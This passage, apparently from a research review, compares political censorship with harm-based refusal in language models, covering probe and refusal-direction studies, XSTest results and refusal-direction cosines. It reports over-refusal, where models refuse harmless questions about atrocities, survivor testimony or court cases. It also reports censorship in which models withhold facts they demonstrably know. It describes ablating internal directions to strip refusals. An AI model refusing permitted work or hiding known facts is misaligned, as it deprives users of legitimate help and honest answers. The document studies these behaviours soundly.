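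The same problem affects the distinction between refusing by topic and refusing by wording, which would be very useful for telling political refusal from harm refusal. Frank argues that Chinese models refuse by topic, so that even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" gets a refusal, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refuses by wording. Phi-4 declined only hostile prompts, such as one that opened by calling Xi Jinping a dictator. One would expect this if its safety training had taught it to avoid inflammatory content and nobody had trained it on Chinese politics. But Phi-4 refused none of the 32 English questions in this comparison, and the Chinese questions it was given were all strongly worded. Testing it on neutral questions in Chinese would show whether it ignores the topic.

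### The same request in Beijing and in Washington

A cleaner way to isolate politics is to change only the country in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* did this with 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition about the minimum wage. These are not history questions, but they show how much a model's political refusals can depend on the country involved. Four current Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0% when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they were set in invented towns. For example, Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in Canada, but for the same petition in China it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels.

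A model's general caution cannot explain a gap of 62 points between otherwise identical requests. Concern for the user's safety might explain part of it, because organising a petition in China can put the organiser at risk. The American models in the study refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other real countries, and this concern could produce that pattern without any political censorship. The gap for Chinese models was almost three times as large, so something else probably contributes to their refusals as well.

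The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests for private research or writing on the same issues (32.6%). Even when the organising supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests. For nonpolitical events like a charity book drive, asking for help with organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so organising by itself was not the main trigger.

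The models distinguished political criticism from organising better than their refusals suggest. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government policy without organising anyone. But when asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify them. The over-refusal therefore does not come from an inability to tell criticism from organising.

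### What a probe can detect

Those classifications show that a model can recognise political content when someone asks it to. To find out whether it does so for an ordinary question, researchers train probes on its internal numbers. Frank's probe for Qwen3-8B works on a table $X$ with 48 rows, one for each prompt, and 4,096 columns, one for each number in the residual stream at the last token. The labels $y$ are 1 for sensitive prompts and 0 for matched ones. The probe's weights are

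$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the second term in the brackets, set by $\lambda$, keeps the weights from growing too large. The formula shows why Frank's probes could sort even shuffled labels perfectly. The probe has 4,096 weights with which to satisfy 48 conditions, so unless the rows of the table duplicate or combine one another, some set of weights will reproduce any labels at all.

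Random labels have no pattern that could carry over to topics left out of the probe's training, so Frank's test on such topics is better evidence.

Even so, the 94 to 100% accuracy that Frank reports for eight models is somewhat inflated, because he picked each model's best layer after seeing the results. When he averaged over a fixed band of middle layers instead, six of the models stayed within 6 points of their original scores, but Zhipu's GLM-4-9B fell from 94.8 to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini from 99.0 to 83.3%. The tests are also tiny. Hong Kong and COVID each contributed only one sensitive prompt and one matched prompt, so a single error on either topic halves its score. Xinjiang was the hardest topic for two of the models, Qwen3-8B (88%) and a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 (75%).

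Frank concludes that the models represent a general concept of political sensitivity. But all the sensitive prompts concern China or its ruling party and the matched ones concern other subjects, so a probe could succeed on a new topic just by detecting that a prompt is about China. The 99.0% result for Phi-4-mini also favours this simpler explanation, because Microsoft had no obvious reason to teach the model what the Chinese government considers sensitive. Comparing the sensitive prompts with uncontroversial questions about China, such as ones about its railways or cuisine, would help to decide between the two explanations.

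There is some evidence that models which censor more have a more stable political direction. When Frank recomputed the direction from random resamples of the same prompts, the new directions in Qwen3-8B had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 on. In Phi-4 and GLM-4, which censor much less, the similarity was between 0.55 and 0.83. All the models received the same prompts, so the greater stability in Qwen3-8B may come from training on these subjects. In Frank's later work on the same model, the signal for sensitive content forms around layers 15 and 16, and the same keyword produces different values depending on the sentence around it, so the model is doing more than matching words.

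### Recognition without refusal

Models with equally accurate probes for political content answer differently, which suggests that recognising the content is not enough to cause censorship. Frank had people read and categorise 32 Chinese answers from each of four models, and a reader could put an answer in more than one category. The results had little relation to the accuracy of the probes.

| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Propaganda | Evasion | Accurate | Refusal |
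|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 derivative, 7B | 93.8% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 3% | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 59% | 34% | 0% |

A second reader's labels matched the first's completely on refusals and closely on propaganda, but only moderately on wrong facts and even less on evasion, so the high evasion figure for Phi-4-mini is the least certain number in the table. This uncertainty doesn't affect the contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4. Both come from Chinese companies and distinguish the sensitive questions internally, yet one recites the party's position and the other mostly gives the facts.

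The evidence that Yi-1.5-9B recognises political questions is weaker than the evidence in the table above, although Frank uses the model as an example of one that recognises such questions but almost never refuses them. He says that probes on Yi were highly accurate, but he leaves Yi out of the results for unseen topics. Refusal rates also don't measure steering, because a model can answer every question and still slant its answers.

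GLM-4 provides stronger evidence, because its probes passed the harder test and people read its answers. It showed some censorship, refusing 12% of the Chinese questions, but it accurately answered most of the questions that stood out in its internal numbers. So a later step must determine how the model responds to a sensitive subject, and the companies' training seems to have set that step differently.

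### Answers without reasoning

When R1 censors a question, it leaves its reasoning section empty and goes straight to a refusal or a stock statement. Naseh and colleagues found this so consistently that they included the missing reasoning in their definition of censorship in R1. Cyberey and Evans found blank reasoning far more often in political refusals than in harm refusals. They also identified directions inside their small R1 derivative that control this "thought suppression". When Frank ablated the political direction in a similar derivative, fragments of reasoning text appeared in its output, which fits Cyberey and Evans's account.

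An empty reasoning section suggests that the reply is determined before the model writes anything about the question. If the training examples paired sensitive questions with an empty reasoning section and a fixed reply, the model would have learned to produce both together. It could then have learned to refuse harmful requests with written reasoning from different examples.

Blank reasoning does not occur everywhere, even among models derived from R1. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through six of these derivatives and found censorship in at most 0.3% of replies. In most of these cases, the model wrote something in the reasoning section first. One derivative, asked about Tiananmen, used that section to introduce itself as an assistant made by DeepSeek and then refused. Cyberey and Evans used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement, but it is hard to say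 how much. Blank reasoning is well established for R1 but less so for the smaller models.

QwQ-32B generated lengthy reasoning before one of its 13 refusals, which followed a request to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. The reasoning included the start of the protests in April 1989, the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, and the army's crackdown on 3 and 4 June. It then concluded that the model could not discuss politically sensitive topics, and the final answer omitted nearly all of these details. The reasoning cited sensitivity and possible misinformation but did not mention injury to anyone. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its answer, so this is only weak evidence that danger did not influence the refusal.

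### The knowledge usually survives

QwQ also refused to give facts it had stated correctly a few lines earlier. GLM-Z1 does something similar across languages. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Qwen3 occasionally answers truthfully about the Uyghurs, which suggests that it retains the knowledge too. In each case, censorship training changed what the model says without removing its knowledge of the facts.

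Frank tried to show this more directly by removing the political direction from GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and the R1 derivative and reading their answers. None of the 32 answers after the intervention replaced the event in question with a different one, so the intervention left the knowledge intact. Frank describes the result as accurate output once the censorship is gone, but the intervention recovered few answers that the models had been withholding. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, partly factual ones rose from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4.

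Qwen3-8B, by contrast, stopped refusing when the political direction was removed but named the wrong event in 39% of 96 answers. It put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief opening to criticism of the Communist Party in the 1950s. Another 20% of answers named the right event but got the date wrong, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that the direction marking an event as sensitive in this model also carries facts about the event, such as what and where Tiananmen was, so he could not remove one without the other.

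The way Frank computed the direction may have contributed to the wrong events in the model's answers. The direction separates Chinese political subjects from other subjects, so it must contain some information about the subject. He also subtracted it at strengths that reverse the model's position along it, which would push the model away from Chinese politics and towards some other famous event. Some of the answers came from settings strong enough to make the text incoherent. But removing a direction based on harmful requests from the same model produced no wrong events, and neither did removing the political direction from the other three models. At least part of the entanglement therefore seems specific to Qwen3-8B.

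### Refusing danger but not politics, and the reverse

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests evidently does not make it refuse political history as well. Many models reliably refuse dangerous requests but almost never refuse political questions. If one mechanism produced both kinds of refusal, they should tend to appear together. By CEIAS's account, the Western models in Pan and Xu's study refused at most 3% of the political questions, while models of this kind routinely decline dangerous requests. Yi probably shows the same pattern. Earlier Yi models refused nearly all the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues gave them, though nobody in these studies measured both kinds of refusal in the same version of Yi.

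None of these studies reports the opposite case, a model that refuses political questions but helps with dangerous requests. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that García-Ferrero and colleagues tested refused or evaded nearly everything in both categories, which is consistent with either one mechanism or two.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* comes closest to a direct comparison. It set 58 political requests against 58 other harmful requests of similar severity and asked whether the gap between Chinese and American models was wider for the political ones. With $r$ for the refusal rate, the quantity of interest is

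$$\Delta = \left(r^{\text{political}}_{\text{China}} - r^{\text{political}}_{\text{US}}\right) - \left(r^{\text{other}}_{\text{China}} - r^{\text{other}}_{\text{US}}\right).$$

$\Delta$ would be zero if the Chinese models were simply stricter about everything. The study found 18.4 percentage points, but with only four models on each side this could easily be chance. Of the 70 possible ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models, 24.3% gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two most permissive American models, lowered $\Delta$ to −0.9. The test therefore gives no reliable evidence that Chinese models as a group refuse political questions more than their general strictness would explain, although changing the country had a large effect within these models.

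The test also uses political requests that are themselves harmful, such as help with rigging an election or planning a coup. A harm detector should respond to those in any model, Chinese or American, so even a larger version of the test would reveal little about how models handle questions of historical fact. A test of that would need to compare political questions like Frank's about Tiananmen with ordinary dangerous requests in the same models.

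Some models refuse dangerous requests but not politically sensitive questions, so a model needs something extra to refuse political questions. This could be a complete second mechanism, or only a link from political subjects to the mechanism the model already uses for danger. A model that refused only political questions would rule out the second possibility, at least for that model. But developers have little reason to build one, and it might be difficult to produce by accident, since models refuse some harmful requests even before post-training.

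## When history is refused because it sounds dangerous

A language model can refuse a question about an atrocity even if nobody trained it to avoid political subjects. Questions about massacres contain words such as "kill", "gas" and "bomb", which also appear in requests for help with violence, and the model may mistake the question for such a request. Counting this error, known as over-refusal, as political refusal would exaggerate the overlap between political refusal and the refusal of dangerous requests.

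### How context changes "kill"

A model starts with the same list of numbers for "kill" whether the sentence is about murder, gardening or software, and its layers then adjust that list to fit the context.

The questions "How were the victims killed?" and "How do I kill weeds?" are both harmless. The first involves human victims and the second asks for instructions, but each has only one of these features. A request for help with murder has both, so a model has to combine information from several words to tell the three apart.

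In the first question, "killed" comes after "were" and "victims", so attention heads can add information about both words to its list, which then represents something like a past killing of people. In the second, "kill" comes before "weeds". Attention heads in most chat models can only draw on earlier text, so the list at "kill" reflects "How do I" but not the target. The list at "weeds" can include information about "kill", and the lists at the template tokens after it can include information about the whole question. By the time a refusal would form, both questions end up far from a request for help with murder if the model combines the words well, but close to one if it gives "kill" too much weight.

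Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words contribute to refusal in eight open models. They studied Qwen3.5-4B most closely. To each of 96 prompts they added either a harm-related word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden", and subtracted one residual stream from the other at the end of the template. They did this with 24 pairs of words. The difference for prompt $p$ and word pair $w$ splits into four parts:

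$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is common to every case, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination. The squared length of the common part was twice that of the word-specific part. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average difference had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with $\mu$, so very different words pushed the model in nearly the same direction. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

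This common push develops after the model has read the word. At the word's own position, the difference was mostly specific to that word and hardly predicted refusal, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 at the end of the template. A word's starting numbers predict how strongly it will push towards refusal, but they don't yet point in that direction. The change to that direction happens mostly in the late layers.

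Changing one word can change whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues replaced one influential word with a synonym in harmless prompts that the models had refused, and refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. They also added one of the ten most influential words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word, and in nearly all of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. The added word therefore seems to have changed what the model took the question to be about.

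The most influential words were sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime. If the same holds for history, a question about mass rape is more likely to trigger a mistaken refusal than one about an artillery battle. The prompts were not specifically about history, though, and all were in English.

### XSTest and its history questions

Researchers had noticed the problem years earlier. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, 25 for each of ten types. One type covers historical events, with questions such as "What happened on the Trail of Tears?", about the forced removal of Native Americans in the 1830s. Another 200 questions are slightly reworded to be unsafe, so that a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything. People read and labelled all the replies.

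| Model in 2023 | History questions fully refused, out of 25 | All safe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 8 | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 1 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 0 | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 6.4% |

The two rows for Llama 2 are the most useful for separating danger from politics. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Llama 2's original prompt told it to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content" and didn't mention history. The model refused to engage with questions that mentioned Hitler when it had this prompt, but explained why he invaded Poland when the prompt was removed. A general warning about harm was thus enough to make it refuse questions about history.

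Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to certain words and phrases and neglects the rest of the sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. Llama 2 sometimes refused even when it recognized that the killing was fictional. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

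Newer models do much better on this test. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. But these scores combine the safe and unsafe questions, so a model could refuse 22 of the 25 history questions and still score 0.95 if it got everything else right.

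DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.95 despite its heavy political censorship, because XSTest looks for confusion about dangerous-sounding words.

Harder tests suggest that over-refusal hasn't gone away. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran current commercial models on several collections of harmless prompts in August 2026. The newest models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest but 15 to 45% of FalseReject, a more recent collection. Many of the refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate classifier rather than the language model.

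### Atrocities, testimony and courts

There are few recent measurements of over-refusal of requests about genocide or war crimes, and the closest come from related tasks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) added a safeguard against disguised harmful requests to three diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On 19 of XSTest's history questions, the safeguard caused four more refusals in two of the models and two more in the third. History was one of only two categories in which refusals rose in all three models. This may be partly because some people disguise harmful requests as questions about the past, and a safeguard that catches those may also catch real history questions.

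In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often on the grounds that the descriptions were too graphic, even though the researchers had stated their purpose. A racial slur in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker didn't mean it as an insult. Historians could face the same refusals when they work with genocide testimony, which is often graphic and may repeat the perpetrators' slurs.

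Explaining a legitimate purpose can even increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that giving four small open models a legal role made them refuse harmless prompts about violence, sex and crime 2 to 20 times as often. The effect persisted with real cases from Switzerland's highest court. A human reader would see a courtroom as a reason to discuss a crime openly, but the legal context apparently made these models treat the requests as more dangerous.

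The evidence on the Holocaust is older or concerns other products. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) audited answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat (the last two since renamed) about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, counting both moralising statements and blocked replies. Bard and Bing Chat were especially unlikely to moralise when asked general questions about the Holocaust, while ChatGPT moralised in 40 to 50% of its answers on most subjects. REFRAME's *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* describes filters that make it hard to produce Holocaust images, and warns that the subject could fade from public memory as a result. According to The Forward's *Google is answering search queries with AI now*, an early version of Google's AI search gave AI answers to almost no Holocaust queries. These last two cases involve product decisions, and neither shows that a language model mistook a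 request about history for a dangerous one.

### Where the mistake arises

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models mostly represented wrongly refused requests, such as the one about strangling options, as harmless. The error may therefore occur after the model has assessed harm, when it decides whether to refuse. The late effect that Zhang and colleagues measured is consistent with this. But the words they added also changed how the model described the request, so in some cases the detection of harm may be wrong too.

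Safety training can produce such errors because a harmful training example contains many harmless words, and the model learns to associate all of them with refusing. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting harmful training requests as harmless ones. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A Llama 3 model refused about 4% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training included harmless examples with helpful answers. Refusals fell to 45% as the researchers moved the wording further from the original. The last versions were also vaguer, so the fall may not be due to wording alone.

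*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each safety reply in the training data into a refusal statement and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

To correct the problem, Xue and colleagues used the rewritten requests to create 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers. These worked better than about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to 59% for a Llama 3 model and to 52% for a Qwen 2.5 model. Both models also became somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests. On one test, the share they failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% for Llama and from 0.5% to 4.9% for Qwen. The Llama model trained with ordinary examples had refused 96% of school maths problems, so a commercial model with milder over-refusal might gain less.

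Zhang and colleagues tried a more cautious intervention, subtracting a little of their word-based direction from Qwen3.5-4B while it ran, and it had a smaller effect. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 88.6% to 85.7%, and refusals of toxic ones hardly changed, but the researchers couldn't rule out a small increase in harmful content. For history, the training approach looks more promising. Developers could pair harmful requests about weapons or killing with historical questions that use the same words, so that the words alone no longer predict a refusal.

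### Telling over-refusal from political refusal

Before testing what caused a refusal, a researcher should check that it didn't come from a filter separate from the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), open-weight models and most OpenAI models never returned an empty reply or a safety flag instead of writing a refusal.

The reason a model gives for refusing is little help in identifying the mechanism behind the refusal. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that refusals of political requests cited safety, law or company policy, or gave no reason. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records GPT-5 declining to repeat some passages, saying it could not verify claims about real people, but repeating many similar passages without objection.

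Rewording the question is more informative. If "How were the protesters killed?" gets a refusal but "How did the protesters die?" gets an answer, the word "killed" probably mattered. A model that refuses every version, however neutral, is more likely to be reacting to the subject. A single refusal after rewording is only weak evidence of this, because most refusals in Zhang and colleagues' tests persisted after one word was changed. Even when rewording gets an answer, the cause can remain unclear, as with Phi-4, which declined only hostile questions about Chinese politics. The researcher also has to read the new answer, since using a milder word such as "incident" may lead to a steered one.

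Comparing similar events in different countries is a better test. Tiananmen and Kent State both involve soldiers shooting protesters, so a detector for violent words should treat them similarly. A model that refuses only the Chinese event must be reacting to something other than violent words. That could be the people involved rather than the politics, because harm refusals also vary with the people a prompt mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates were among the lowest for prompts about Americans, Canadians or the French, and among the highest in GPT-4o for prompts about Chinese people or Iranians. Among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims, which could affect questions about the Holocaust or the Uyghurs.

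Comparing events within one country avoids much of this problem. In the Nanjing Massacre of 1937, Japanese troops killed large numbers of Chinese civilians. It was at least as violent as Tiananmen, but the Chinese government commemorates it. If a model describes Nanjing in detail but refuses to discuss Tiananmen, violent words and the mention of Chinese people can't easily explain the difference.

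The language of the question affects both kinds of refusal. Harm refusal is often strongest in English. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open models refused 83 to 100% of harmful prompts in English but only 5 to 60% in Somali. Over-refusal can follow the same pattern. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts about social groups in English and none of the equivalent prompts in Swahili. Political refusal tends to be strongest in the language of the government concerned, as it was for the Chinese and Russian models in earlier tests. So if a model answers questions about Tiananmen in English but refuses them in Chinese, the refusal looks more like political refusal than harm refusal.

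*IndicSafe* (2026) found an exception here too. A Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, a language in which its safety training is unlikely to be strongest. A researcher can check for this kind of over-refusal by also asking about Nanjing in Chinese. If the model refuses that question too, the problem may be how it handles violent subjects in Chinese rather than a political rule.

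## Whether the two refusals use the same directions and attention heads

Well-chosen questions can show that a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen for political reasons, but not whether that refusal uses the same internal parts as a refusal to help with a bomb. Two 2026 preprints, both written by Frank alone, look for shared parts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compares directions, and *How Alignment Routes* traces attention heads. The second also appears on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

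### Cosines in five models

In each of five models, Frank computed a harm direction and a political direction at each layer. The harm direction comes from comparing 120 harmful prompts with 120 harmless ones. Half of the pairs cover subjects such as fraud, drugs, violence and cybersecurity, and the other half use requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful behaviours. The political direction comes from comparing only 24 questions about a narrow set of subjects sensitive in China with 24 matched controls. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions.

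| Layers | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B | DeepSeek R1 derivative, 7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 32–36 | – | −0.06 | – | – | −0.02 |

In every model except GLM-4-9B, the two directions are nearly perpendicular at almost every depth. Frank gives 0.07 as the highest cosine in these four models but overlooks the −0.14 in Yi's early layers. That value is still small, and its negative sign is evidence against a shared signal.

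Random directions would also have cosines near zero. To see how near, turn the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first entry of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and a typical entry has size

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

The cosine of 0.06 in Qwen3-8B could reflect a faint common signal or chance. It is about four times the chance baseline, but that baseline assumes every direction is equally likely, and activations in a real model tend to vary together. If the differences between prompts effectively used only 200 dimensions, a typical chance cosine would be 0.07.

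Even if the overlap is real, it is small. If the political and harm differences are equally long, a cosine of 0.06 means that moving from a control question to a sensitive one shifts the model's activations only 6% as far along the harm direction as moving from a harmless request to a harmful one. We would expect a much larger shift if Qwen3-8B classed questions about Tiananmen as dangerous, as it does requests for explosives.

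### How certain the cosines are

A different choice of prompts would have given slightly different directions. To estimate how much this matters, Frank used the bootstrap. 1,000 times, he drew a new set of prompts from his originals, allowing repeats, and recomputed both directions and their cosine. For Qwen3-8B at layer 18, the original cosine was 0.06, and the interval containing the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ran from −0.07 to 0.11. The intervals for the R1 derivative, Phi-4-mini and Yi were similar and also included zero.

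These intervals probably sit a little too low. In all four models, the original cosine lies near the top of the interval, whereas one might expect it near the middle. The likely reason is that resampling adds noise to both directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise is almost perpendicular to everything else, so it lengthens a direction without adding to the overlap. If $a$ and $b$ are the true directions and $e_a$ and $e_b$ the errors in measuring them, the measured cosine is roughly

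$$\cos(a,b)\cdot\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert e_a\rVert^2}}\cdot\frac{\lVert b\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert b\rVert^2+\lVert e_b\rVert^2}}.$$

Both fractions are below 1, so random error shrinks the measured cosine. If each were 0.8, a true cosine of 0.10 would be measured as 0.064. The two directions could therefore overlap somewhat more in the four models than the table shows, but errors of this size couldn't reduce a true cosine of 0.9 to the values in the table.

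An earlier version of the analysis used only 8 harm pairs and produced very different cosines. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which made the two kinds of refusal appear to converge there. The cosine was 0.83 for Yi and −0.11 for GLM at layer 6, so the earlier version missed the strongest overlap in the comparison, which was in GLM. Frank attributes these results to noise. An average over 8 pairs does have almost four times the random error of an average over 120, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

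His own check suggests that the small number of pairs was only part of the problem. When he repeatedly drew 8 pairs from the larger collection, the 95% interval for Yi's cosine was 0.10 wide, so drawing only 8 pairs would almost never turn a cosine near zero into 0.83. The original 8 pairs were therefore probably of a different kind from the later ones, perhaps because their harmful and harmless prompts also differed in wording or subject. The harm directions from the two collections had a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.44 with each other, so they measured noticeably different things.

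Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 harm pairs for this kind of comparison, well above the 24 pairs used for the political direction.

### GLM-4-9B, the exception

With the original 24 political questions, the directions for politically sensitive questions and harmful requests nearly coincided in the early layers of GLM-4-9B, with a cosine of 0.93. When Frank replaced those questions with 24 others, covering eight topics at different levels of provocation, the cosine at layer 6 fell to 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.30. At layer 12 it was 0.27, and that interval also included zero.

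Frank suggests that Zhipu, the model's developer, may have reused its harm detection for a few narrow political topics. This would explain why only the narrower questions show the overlap. It would also be the clearest known case of a single detector for both kinds of content.

The rest of the evidence on GLM makes this less convincing. The overlap is strongest in layers 4 to 6, falls to 0.19 by layers 20 to 24, and then disappears, so it does not last into the layers where a refusal would take its final form. GLM also censors little, so if its early layers did represent these topics as harmful, that rarely led to a refusal.

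The political direction in GLM is also unstable. The versions that Frank computed from resampled prompts had cosines of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original. If those figures hold for the early layers, the political direction was closer to the harm direction than to resampled versions of itself. One would expect this if a few unusual prompts dominated the average, since any resample without them would point somewhere else. The other four models received the same prompts and showed no such overlap, so the cause would have to involve how GLM processes the wording.

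Frank also compared the political directions of two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, and found a cosine of 0.004. He takes this as a sign that each model learned its own representation of political sensitivity. But cosines are informative only within one model, because the 50th number in one model's residual stream need not represent the same thing as the 50th number in another's. The two directions would usually look unrelated even if both models represented the subject in exactly the same way.

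### What a cosine of zero leaves open

Two perpendicular directions can still trigger the same refusal stage. In a model with only two internal numbers, ordinary prompts could sit at $(0,0)$, harmful prompts at $(2,0)$ and political prompts at $(0,2)$, with the model refusing whenever the two numbers add up to more than 1.

The harm direction is $(2,0)$ and the political direction is $(0,2)$, so their cosine is

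$$\frac{2\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 2}{2\cdot 2} = 0.$$

Yet one rule, the sum, decides both refusals. To disable that rule, a researcher can ablate the direction $(1,1)$:

$$(2,0) \rightarrow (2,0) - (1,1) = (1,-1), \qquad (0,2) \rightarrow (0,2) - (1,1) = (-1,1).$$

Both sums are now 0, so the model answers both kinds of prompt. If the researcher ablates only the harm direction, harmful prompts move to $(0,0)$ and the model answers them, but political prompts stay at $(0,2)$ and the model still refuses them. In this model, the two kinds of refusal have separate detectors but share the final stage.

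In a real model, each later layer could likewise read several perpendicular directions and combine them. Frank says Qwen3-8B may have such a hidden interaction, because of what happened when he removed the harm direction.

The measured cosines are also weak evidence about a common refusal stage, because Frank's political direction separates sensitive questions from control questions whether or not the model refuses them. In Frank's baseline runs, the models answered most of the sensitive questions. Phi-4-mini refused 6% of them, Qwen3-8B refused about a quarter, and Yi refused none in English. The political direction therefore mostly captures subject matter, not refusal.

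A small calculation shows how far this can dilute a common signal. Let $t$, $h$ and $r$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, standing for political subject matter, harmful subject matter and refusal. Suppose that both kinds of refusal use exactly the same signal $r$, that the model refuses every harmful prompt but only a quarter of the political ones, and that subject matter moves the residual stream twice as far as refusal does. The averages then give

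$$v_{\text{political}} = 2t + 0.25\,r, \qquad v_{\text{harm}} = 2h + r,$$

$$\cos(v_{\text{political}}, v_{\text{harm}}) = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{4.0625}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.055.$$

This nearly matches what Frank measured in Qwen3-8B, even though the imaginary model uses a single refusal signal for everything. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a model with one refusal signal from a model with two. The match is not evidence that Qwen3-8B uses a single signal, because the lengths here are invented.

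A better comparison would hold the subject constant within each direction. One direction would separate political questions the model refuses from political questions it answers, and the other would separate refused harmful requests from answered ones. Researchers could measure both directions at the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. Qwen3-8B refuses enough political questions for this comparison, but Yi doesn't, so Yi's near-zero cosines don't show how a political refusal would work.

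The cosines are better evidence about detection. If a model recognised political sensitivity mainly through its harm detector, the two directions would overlap strongly even when no refusal followed. Four of the five models show no such overlap, which is fairly good evidence against a single dominant detector for forbidden content at the layers Frank measured. The two directions could still share a small component, which could have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter test of independence addresses that possibility.

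### Commands and questions

Requests for dangerous help are often commands ("Write a guide to..."), while people usually ask about history in questions ("What happened at..."). A direction that seems to represent danger or politics might therefore partly represent whether the prompt is a command or a question.

Differences in sentence form can raise or lower the cosine between the harm and political directions. Suppose a model represents each prompt with three numbers, for harm, politics and sentence form. If a researcher compares harmful commands with harmless questions, the harm direction might be $(1,0,3)$. If the sensitive political prompts are also commands and their controls are questions, the political direction might be $(0,1,3)$. The cosine is then $9/10$, although harm and politics have nothing in common in this model. If the political prompts are questions and their controls are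 commands, the political direction becomes $(0,1,-3)$ and the cosine falls to $-9/10$. When each prompt has a control of the same form, the third number cancels and the cosine is 0.

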